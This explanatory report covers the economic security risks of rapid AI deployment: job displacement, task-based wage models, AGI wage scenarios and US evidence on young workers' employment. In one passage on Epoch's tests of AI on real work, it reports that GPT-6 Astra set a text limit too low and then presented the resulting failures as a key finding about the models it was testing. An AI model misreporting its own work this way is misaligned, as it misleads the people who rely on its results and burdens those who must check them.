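# Economic security risks from rapid AI deployment: job loss, concentrated gains and competitive pressure

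## What is economic security, and how could rapid AI deployment threaten it?

For a household, economic security is protection from a large fall in income that it cannot replace. A family that lives on one call-centre wage may lose its home within months if the job goes and the only other work nearby pays half as much, even if the family was never poor before. For a state, economic security is the ability to keep the economy working without another power coercing it or a shock destabilising it. Germany fell short of this in 2022, when Russia, which had supplied about half of the country's imported gas, cut off deliveries during the war in Ukraine.

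Generative AI (software that produces text, code, images or speech on request) can threaten household incomes across many occupations at once, whereas most labour-saving machines affect one trade at a time. The same model can draft a contract, write a program and answer a customer's complaint, so an improvement to it can affect all of these jobs. Wages supply much of the tax revenue of rich countries, so if many people lose wages together, the government collects less just when it owes more in benefits. States could also become dependent on foreign suppliers, because a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable models. If a country's banks and hospitals come to run on a foreign model, the supplier could raise its price or cut off the service.

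None of this has to happen, and economists and AI researchers disagree about how much of it will.

### Three pressures

The first pressure is what economists call displacement, when people lose work because AI now does it, whether through layoffs or hiring that never happens. Its counterpart is reinstatement, the creation of new tasks and jobs for people. How badly displacement hurts a household depends on income replacement, the share of the lost pay that the worker recovers through a new job, benefits or other transfers. A clerk who loses a $40,000 job, finds another at $24,000 and collects $4,000 in benefits has replaced 70% of the lost pay, leaving a 30% shortfall that makes the household less secure.

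The gains from cheaper production may also go to only a few people, firms or countries. The usual measure is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to owners of capital such as buildings, shares and data centres. Suppose an economy earns 100 and workers get 60 of it. If AI then raises income to 120 and owners keep the whole increase, workers still get 60, but the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. Nobody's pay fell in this example, so a falling labour share is only limited evidence of harm and needs to be read alongside pay.

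The last pressure is competition that rewards early deployment. A company that replaces a hundred phone agents with software keeps the savings, while taxpayers fund the agents' unemployment benefits and the shops where they spent their wages lose sales. Economists call these costs externalities, meaning effects of a decision that fall on others, so the decision-maker has no reason to count them. A manager who does count them and holds back may lose customers to a rival who doesn't. Governments can face a similar bind when they fear falling behind another country. When moving first brings an advantage, competitors race, each giving up some caution for speed.

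### Capability, exposure, adoption and displacement

People who argue about AI and jobs often confuse four different quantities. For example, someone reads that AI "can do" 60% of an occupation's tasks and concludes that 60% of the jobs will disappear. Customer service is a good occupation for showing how the four differ.

Capability is what a system can do when someone tries it. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes a study in a large call centre that gave support agents an AI assistant. Productivity rose 15% overall. Novices and less-skilled agents resolved 30% more issues per hour, while the most skilled did not improve and the quality of their responses fell slightly. The software could therefore help people do this job, but the study doesn't show whether it could have handled the calls alone.

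Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for. Researchers measure it by listing the tasks and scoring each one. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes a version that researchers at the AI company Anthropic devised. Tasks that people hand over to AI count in full, tasks where AI helps count half, and tasks that AI cannot feasibly do count as zero. The score is the weighted time spent on these tasks divided by the total time spent on all tasks. In an invented example, a support agent spends 40% of the week on routine questions that people hand over to AI, 30% on harder cases where AI helps, and 30% on work AI cannot do. The exposure score is 40 + 15 = 55%. This score reflects which tasks AI affects, and does not measure the hours people spend using AI or the number of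 jobs lost.

Adoption means actual use, and some of the most detailed US figures on it come from a nationally representative survey of adults aged 18 to 64 run by three economists, Bick, Blandin and Deming. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes the method. Each worker names their occupation, sees the ten most important tasks listed for it in a database sponsored by the Labor Department, and ticks the ones they do. Workers who use AI on the job then say which of the ticked tasks it regularly helps with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

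Workers in some occupations similar to customer service use AI very little. The rate is 7.6% among receptionists and information clerks and 16.8% among medical secretaries and administrative assistants. Exposure scores predict 61% for the latter group, and Bick and colleagues link the gap to the sensitive records these workers handle. The scores can also be too low, as with laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% of whom use AI on the job, roughly double the prediction. Across occupations and tasks, some exposure measures explain about half of the variation in adoption, which makes them reasonably good for ranking but much too imprecise to support a claim about any one job.

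Surveys of workers can miss AI that operates without them. This is a particular problem for measuring adoption in customer service, where a company can have software answer calls with no agent involved who could report it.

Displacement, the last of the four quantities, depends on choices that the other three don't determine. If call volume stays the same, a 15% productivity gain lets 87 agents do the work of 100. The manager can displace workers, either by cutting 13 posts or by not replacing people who leave, or can keep everyone and shorten the queue. SIEPR reports that employment of young customer service representatives has fallen since late 2022, while employment of older ones has held steady or grown, though how much of this AI caused is disputed.

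### What AI can do at work in late 2026

Benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) tend to consist of tidy problems with answers that are easy to grade, unlike most jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore tried models on its own staff's work. The latest round, in November 2026, covered six models, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). They included the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on the index.

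*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how the October round was graded. That round covered 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked each output against a list of what they would look for in an employee's work, and the score is the percentage of items the output satisfied. A score of 100% means Epoch would be content to hand the task over to AI.

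A model that scores 65% may have satisfied only the easy items, and a human reviewer would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs, so the score does not mean the model is 65% of the way to automating the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A junior researcher might set the limit too low, but the misreporting is more worrying because whoever relies on the result has to know enough to catch it, and that person's time reduces whatever the automation saved.

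Two facts count against this conclusion. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing it, so the finding that no model passed applies only to the remaining tasks. Also, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the best average in October, at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in under a month, and the whole gain came from Anthropic's models.

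Epoch is also one small research organisation. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work, using real freelance projects in architecture, video, audio, data analysis, web apps and other fields. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and count the project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about double the 8.3% of another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. Newer models have appeared since, so 15.8% is probably a low estimate for late 2026.

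Both tests measure whether AI can do a whole piece of work to a professional standard. It usually can't, but it is improving fast. As the call-centre arithmetic shows, an employer can need fewer people long before AI can do this.

### How much people use it

The share of US workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth column. Other surveys give quite different numbers. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports new Census Bureau data in which about 55% of workers use it, while SIEPR cites a Census survey of businesses in which only about 20% of firms use AI. Much of the difference comes from whom the surveys ask and how they count the answers. Large firms adopt AI more than small ones, so a plain count of firms gives a lower figure than a count weighted by employees. SIEPR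 notes that the gap between surveys narrows considerably when all of them use employment weights.

A headcount of users is also a poor measure of how much work people do with AI, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as someone who works with it all day. Hours of use are a better measure. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, draws on the survey by Bick and colleagues and shows that employed adults used generative AI for 4.1% of their work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. On a 40-hour week, that is a rise from about an hour and forty minutes to two and a half hours.

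The time saved is smaller. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), the data series by Bick and colleagues behind that post, puts it at 1.4% of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly 34 and 52 minutes of a 40-hour week. (The blog post starts at 1.6%, the value for the first quarter of 2025.) These figures are averages over all employed adults, including non-users, who count as zero. Dividing time saved by time spent using AI gives a saving of about twenty minutes per hour of use.

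The time savings are respondents' guesses rather than measurements. People who used AI for their job in the previous week say how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it, choosing from brackets that run from less than one hour to more than four. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, an early report on the survey, also gives only a wide range for the hours of AI use, between 1.3% and 5.4% of total work hours. The upward trend is easier to believe than the exact level, since every quarter's figures rely on the same kind of guesswork.

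Bick and colleagues describe AI use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. Yet in fewer than 3% of tasks do most of the people who do the task use AI for it, and that share never exceeds 70%. Even in occupations where AI use is common, such as information security, where 85% of workers use it, different workers use it for different parts of the job. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference in how many tasks people use AI for. Experience with AI seems to matter more. People with at least six months of practice use it for more of their work, which suggests that use would deepen for a while even if the models stopped improving.

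If employers had turned every saved hour into fewer staff and kept output the same, employment would now be about 2% lower than otherwise. Meng and Chen used US household survey data to re-estimate two comparisons of more and less exposed occupations. Neither shows a clear fall in employment, but they found both too imprecise to rule out that employers had cut staff for every hour saved. A study that finds no effect at this level of use is therefore weak evidence that AI displaces nobody. Total losses could also exceed 2%, because that figure leaves out the phone lines that software answers with no worker present, and a few occupations could lose a much larger share of jobs than the average.

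## When does automation reduce jobs and pay, and when does it raise them?

Economists usually approach this question with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in papers from 2018 and 2019. They picture production as a long list of tasks, and firms give each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less. In the simplest version every task takes an equal slice of spending, so the wage bill (everything employers pay to workers) comes down to a short formula:

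wage bill = share of tasks that people do × output

Automation lowers the share because machines take over tasks that people did, which is called displacement. It also raises output, because firms automate to cut costs, and cheaper production leaves customers with more money to spend on other things, some of which people still make. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this increase in output the productivity effect. The share then rises again as new tasks appear that people do better than machines, which is called reinstatement.

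Suppose output is 100 and people do 60% of the tasks, so the wage bill is 60. If their share falls to 50%, output has to rise by 20% to keep the wage bill the same. If new tasks bring the share back up to 54%, a rise of about 11% is enough. If output grows by less than the required amount, total pay falls, through fewer jobs, lower wages or both. The formula alone doesn't determine which.

A 20% rise in output is a lot to expect from automating a tenth of all tasks. On a rough calculation, the machines would have to do those tasks for about a sixth of what people cost. If they cost 80% as much as people, output rises by only about 2% and the wage bill drops from 60 to 51. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, where the machine is just good enough to replace the worker but saves little. A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for workers as a group than a brilliant one that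 takes over the same tasks. One example is supermarket self-checkout, where the shop saves on cashiers but pays for the machines, and customers do the scanning. An AI phone agent whose mistakes take up a lot of staff time could be another.

The equal slices are a simplification. When AI gets cheaper, firms may buy so much more that their spending on it rises relative to wages, or they may buy only a little more and spend less on it overall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that more AI lowers the labour share only in the first case, when firms can easily replace labour with AI. In the paper's baseline, 10% more AI capital cuts the labour share by about 1%, though real wages can rise at the same time.

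### How automation can add jobs in the trade it changes

In a single trade, employment also depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, shows why higher productivity raises employment only when this elasticity is above 1. If workers become 1% more productive and competition makes firms pass the saving on to customers, the price falls by about 1%. With an elasticity of 2, sales then rise by about 2% and the trade needs about 1% more workers, while with an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by only about 0.5% and it needs about 0.5% fewer.

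In the call-centre example, 87 agents could do the work of 100 if the number of calls stayed the same. But if cheaper support leads companies to offer more of it, the work would need 115 agents at a demand elasticity of 2, and 93 at an elasticity of 0.5.

Automation first raised employment in the American cotton industry and later reduced it. Power looms arrived in 1814, and over the nineteenth century output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold. Consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making it took more than three times as much labour. While cloth was expensive, most people owned little of it, and each price cut made new uses affordable, such as more clothes or curtains. Eventually people had about as much cloth as they wanted. Bessen estimates that the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price, fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. The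 makers of broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for part of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

These elasticities are very rough, though steel and cars show the same drop from well above 1 to nearly 0. With AI, the trades most likely to grow are those whose services many people want but can't afford. Legal advice could be one, but payroll processing probably isn't, because a company with 200 employees needs 200 payslips a month however cheap they become.

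All of this assumes that people still do part of the work. If software handles calls from start to finish, a rise in calls doesn't create more work for agents. Complete replacement has been rare so far. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen finds only one, elevator operator, that disappeared mainly because of automation. But that record is based on earlier machines, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI learned to do whole jobs.

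### If AI can do nearly every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies how wages might change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. It ranks tasks by complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by the computing power, or compute, a machine needs to do them. Either people or machines can do the tasks below a steadily rising threshold, and only people can do those above it. The tasks also depend on one another, like the stages of building a house, so a shortage in one holds back the rest.

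Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation crowds workers into fewer remaining tasks, which lowers their pay. Investment in machines raises pay, because as machine work becomes more plentiful, the human work needed alongside it becomes more valuable. Pay can rise for a long time and then drop suddenly. In one illustration, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%. Rising pay during the early stages of automation is therefore weak evidence that workers will be safe later.

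Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, which differ mainly in how many tasks remain out of reach for machines and for how long.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain | Wages rise indefinitely, and output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
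| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Wages collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

"Collapse" here means a worker ends up earning only what a unit of capital earns. With the paper's parameter values, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. Output grows by 18% a year in the long run, so the labour share falls towards zero as capital accumulates.

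Wages can also fall while people still do many tasks. With the same parameters, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh chose these parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so the percentages are not forecasts. They are less useful than the finding that a moderate pace of automation can help workers while a faster one hurts them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also says that wages may decline "even if full automation is never reached".

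### Scarce computing power

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on the task model, works out where an economy with AGI would end up. He assumes that some finite amount of compute can replace any kind of human work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, can stay the same size without limiting growth.

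AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because the compute needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere. People still earn wages, since each hour they work frees up compute for another use. But employers won't pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job, which caps wages. The cap also applies to jobs that people still do without AI, because employers would automate them if wages rose above it.

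Labour's share of income falls to zero even though pay does not. In a hypothetical example, all human work is worth 100 units of compute and data centres supply another 100 units, so workers earn half of all income. If the data centres grow to 9,900 units and the value of each unit stays the same, workers' pay does not change, but it falls to 1% of all income.

That point may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21 in 2023. On these figures, the computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The comparison may make AGI look further away than it is, because a program can do some tasks with far less computation than a brain uses, as a pocket calculator does with arithmetic.

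Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher with AGI than in an economy with no computers at all. If they weren't, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as people did in the past and earn the old wages. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, where wages fall from a level that machines had already helped to raise. In their model, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation. Workers could thus earn more than their ancestors did but much less than they do today. Restrepo's result also covers only total pay, so particular groups can lose.

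In *Discussion*, a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that it is unclear whether moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Annual performance gains in general-purpose processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the graphics chips that run AI have kept improving for longer. Even when AI can do a task, it may cost more than a person. A computer vision study they cite estimates that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

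Expensive compute can therefore protect jobs for a while. When AI first becomes able to do a new set of tasks, there may be too few chips to run it, so people keep doing most of the work. Korinek and Suh find that wages fall as firms add chips, then recover once machines have fully taken over those tasks and further investment makes the remaining human work more valuable. In Restrepo's account, the transition is gradual while compute is the limit, but if compute is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, each breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's pay.

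### What could keep human work scarce

The main reply to these models is that customers sometimes pay for the person as well as the product. The economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, and includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality in it. He argues in *What will be scarce?* that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will have more to spend and will spend more of it there. Something similar happened with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. People ate more but spent a smaller share of their income on food, and workers moved to factories and then to services. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices explain the rest.

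This history can't show how much of the demand for services is a demand for people, because diners who wanted a better restaurant had to pay for waiters when no machine could do the job. Imas and a co-author tested the preference for human work more directly by asking people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-generated one. This is decent evidence that human origin matters in art, but weak evidence about nursing. Imas claims only that the labour share won't shrink to zero, not that it will stay at its current level.

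Even a mild taste for human work could, in principle, keep the labour share high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives a simple example in which unlimited machine-made goods can provide ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one. Each extra machine-made good is worth less than the last, while the supply of human services stays fixed at one unit per person. Labour gets about 12% of spending when there are two units of machine-made goods per person, 52% when there are five, and 99% when there are ten. At ten units, people have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, so they will pay very little for more of them but will still pay for human services.

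Forethought doubts that this will happen. People may never get enough of some things that machines could provide, such as extra years of life. Other things, like natural beaches, will stay scarce without employing anyone. Human services also take time to enjoy, and an evening at a concert becomes less attractive when something far more entertaining is available at home. The arts, entertainment and recreation sector is already small, with wages of less than 0.6% of US GDP.

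Law and custom can also keep people in work that AI could do. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) separates carrying out a task from judging the result, which often stays with a person because of licensing or liability rules. If AI reduces the human labour needed to carry out tasks by 10%, an occupation that spends 75% of its labour carrying them out needs 7.5% less labour for the same output, and one that spends 57% needs 5.7% less. Korinek and Suh consider societies that reserve some jobs for people, such as judges and priests. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing, but a society that had to hold back automation on a large scale to keep that many would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation could produce.

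Physical limits can help workers or hurt them. If robots can't repair a roof, roofers stay scarce and their pay can rise with the economy. But if the limit is land or minerals, their owners collect the gains. When Korinek and Suh add such a fixed resource to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks can always be done only by people.

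The level of pay therefore depends a great deal on whether investment keeps up with automation. The labour share depends mainly on whether there is work that only people can do and on which spending grows as fast as the economy. Restrepo assumes there isn't, because enough compute can make up for any missing human touch. He asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. Thompson and colleagues offer the counterexample of athletes, whose struggle is what audiences pay to see. But a world with human athletes and judges could still have a labour share close to zero. To prevent that, people would have to keep choosing the human version across a large part of the economy, even when the machine's is cheaper and works better. The evidence so far on whether they would is slight and mixed. Starbucks cut staff and automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was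 a mistake and is now hiring more baristas, while many passengers prefer a Waymo robotaxi to a car with a driver.

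## Has AI cost people their jobs so far?

US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000. According to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), unemployment fell because the labour force shrank by 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. The labour force includes only people who have a job or are looking for one, so someone who gives up looking no longer counts as unemployed.

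The November jobs report is poor evidence about AI either way. The loss of 6,000 jobs is tiny compared with monthly changes earlier in the year, which ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The largest cuts were in leisure and hospitality (31,000) and in transport and warehousing (13,000), where much of the work is physical. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, partly because of investment in AI. Slow hiring is also less of a sign of weakness when the labour force is shrinking. The economist Dean Baker notes that employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over the last three months (quoted in Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*). With almost no net immigration, that is enough to stop unemployment from rising, by most estimates.

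Economists try to isolate AI's effect by comparing occupations with high and low AI exposure. These comparisons show no mass job loss in the US, but several show young people having a harder time getting into exposed occupations. The main dispute is how much of this difficulty AI caused.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of those clients from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups, using ratings of how readily a language model could automate each job's tasks, and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

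The study found no economy-wide job losses. By June 2026, employment had risen about 6% across the sample and about 4% in the most exposed of the five occupation groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same two groups grew about 10%, so a general slump in these occupations can't explain the gap.

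The 19% figure can overstate how many young people went without work. Suppose the exposed group and the other group each start with 100 workers, and five would-be programmers take restaurant jobs instead. The exposed group now has 95 workers and the other has 105, a gap of nearly 10%, although just five people moved and all of them have jobs. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

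Layoffs don't explain the gap either. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Instead, hiring fell behind in the exposed occupations. This hurt people trying to start a career, while most of those who already had these jobs kept them.

How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Anthropic sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude into those where the user hands over a task and those where the user works on it with the AI. In occupations where users hand over tasks more often than average (by one standard deviation), employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Collaborative use was not linked to losses, and among workers over 40 it was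 associated with slightly higher employment. This pattern is the paper's best reason for suspecting AI, because it is hard to see why other causes, such as higher interest rates, would hit young people hardest in the occupations where users hand work to a chatbot.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap, partly because exposed occupations employ more graduates. Adjusting for education halves the difference in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9, and leaves it only marginally significant. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that degree courses teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, so 18 is closer to the truth. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 is closer. Education probably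 doesn't explain the whole gap, since exposed occupations with few graduates also lost young workers.

The timing of the decline also complicates attributing it to AI. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones. Since mid-2020 it has fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal can't explain them. But the decline began before ChatGPT's release, and its original causes may still be contributing.

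The gap is also much smaller in national data, so the 19% figure should not be treated as a national estimate. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 is about 2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Young workers may also have moved to firms outside the ADP sample, which has few small employers.

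### Slower hiring in other data

Government payroll records show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used records that link workers to their employers and measured exposure to AI by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these industry-state combinations, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from a drop in hires. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured relative to the number of young workers employed, which had shrunk.

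Tucker finds that the drop in hires began immediately after ChatGPT's release. This makes the drop harder to attribute to AI, because few employers can have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months. Managers may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to do more soon, or the drop may have had another cause. In the ADP data, the decline appears later. Meng and Chen cite a follow-up note by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms, the decline becomes statistically detectable only in 2024. That timing better fits the spread of AI at work.

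Three regional Federal Reserve banks have studied how people move in and out of work. The Dallas Fed's *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco, uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. The share of 20-to-24-year-olds working in the third of occupations most exposed to AI fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Layoffs did not rise. The share fell mostly because fewer people moved straight into these jobs from outside the labour force, for example from college. Even if everyone missing from these jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher.

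*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Cleveland Fed, also finds no faster job loss in occupations exposed to AI. Unemployment has risen more there since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find new work. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), from the Richmond Fed, likewise finds that the chance of leaving unemployment fell more in highly exposed occupations. But across the labour force it fell most among people with stable work histories, so beginners are not the only people facing a harder job market.

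Atkinson and Yamco found that young unemployed people from exposed occupations were getting jobs about as often as everyone else, whereas Kaymak found that they were slower to find work. Atkinson and Yamco's data end over a year before Kaymak's paper appeared. The survey is also not well suited to this question, because it records an unemployed person's last occupation, not the one they want. A computer science graduate who never finds a programming job and then loses a café job counts as an unemployed café worker. Unemployment by occupation can therefore miss people whom AI kept out of the jobs they wanted.

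The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the two groups extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. That trend implies about 33.4 million such jobs today, 1.5 million more than the actual total of about 31.9 million.

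The 1.5 million figure is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI, because it includes the effect of anything that slowed white-collar growth after 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and slower growth in the labour force would also add to the shortfall. Two of their other findings depend less on the old trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it barely changed across the broader economy.

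### Studies that find no effect

If AI is making first jobs harder to get, people who graduated in 2026 should have had an especially hard time finding work that summer. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this using Current Population Survey data on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers.

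Fairlie and Wu found no spike in young graduates' unemployment. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. They then included people who said they wanted a job but weren't actively searching, whom the official rate leaves out. The resulting rate was almost two percentage points higher, but it did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

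This is good evidence that the entry-level market did not collapse in 2026, when AI was more widely used than in any earlier summer, but weaker evidence against a gradual effect. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four years, so if AI had been slowing hiring since 2023, their baseline would already include some of the damage. SIEPR puts new graduates' unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Employment figures also don't show when a graduate who wanted to be an analyst works in a shop instead.

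*Class of 2026*, a series from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a US think tank, finds that unemployment has risen over the last three years among both young graduates and young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. EPI concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness in the youth job market, and blames a low rate of hiring across the economy. This is a strong argument against AI as the main cause of youth unemployment, but AI could still be making things worse in particular occupations. The ADP analysis compares young workers in more and less exposed jobs, and a slump that hit all young people equally would leave no gap between them.

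The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has looked for effects of AI in US employment data since 2025. Its first analysis, summarised in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the shift had begun before AI was widely used. Exposure to AI had no apparent relation to changes in employment or unemployment. An update of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

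The most precise finding of no effect comes from a Danish study, *Large language models, small labor market effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). Humlum and Vestergaard could observe who used chatbots, whereas most US studies have to infer this from occupations. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, according to a summary of an earlier version by Empirical Economics of AI, a website that catalogues such studies. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

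After two years, earnings and hours had not changed measurably, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of heavy users, early adopters and early-career jobs. Some users changed occupation or reorganised their tasks, but with no net change in pay or hours. Meng and Chen also cite a 2026 follow-up, which found that the decline in young Danish workers' employment is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage AI use. If AI were causing the decline, one would expect it to be concentrated there.

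The Danish results are the best evidence against the view that AI had already cost many people their jobs by late 2024. They are weaker evidence about 2026, when AI systems can carry out much longer pieces of work. Comparing workplaces can also miss effects that reach both groups being compared. A firm without AI might shrink because it loses customers to a rival that has it, or stop hiring because it plans to adopt AI next year.

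### How much job loss could these studies have missed?

Meng and Chen re-estimated two US comparisons, one of which follows the Yale Budget Lab's design. They calculated that neither had enough statistical power (the ability to detect a real effect) to rule out the job losses that would occur if employers cut staff for every hour AI saved.

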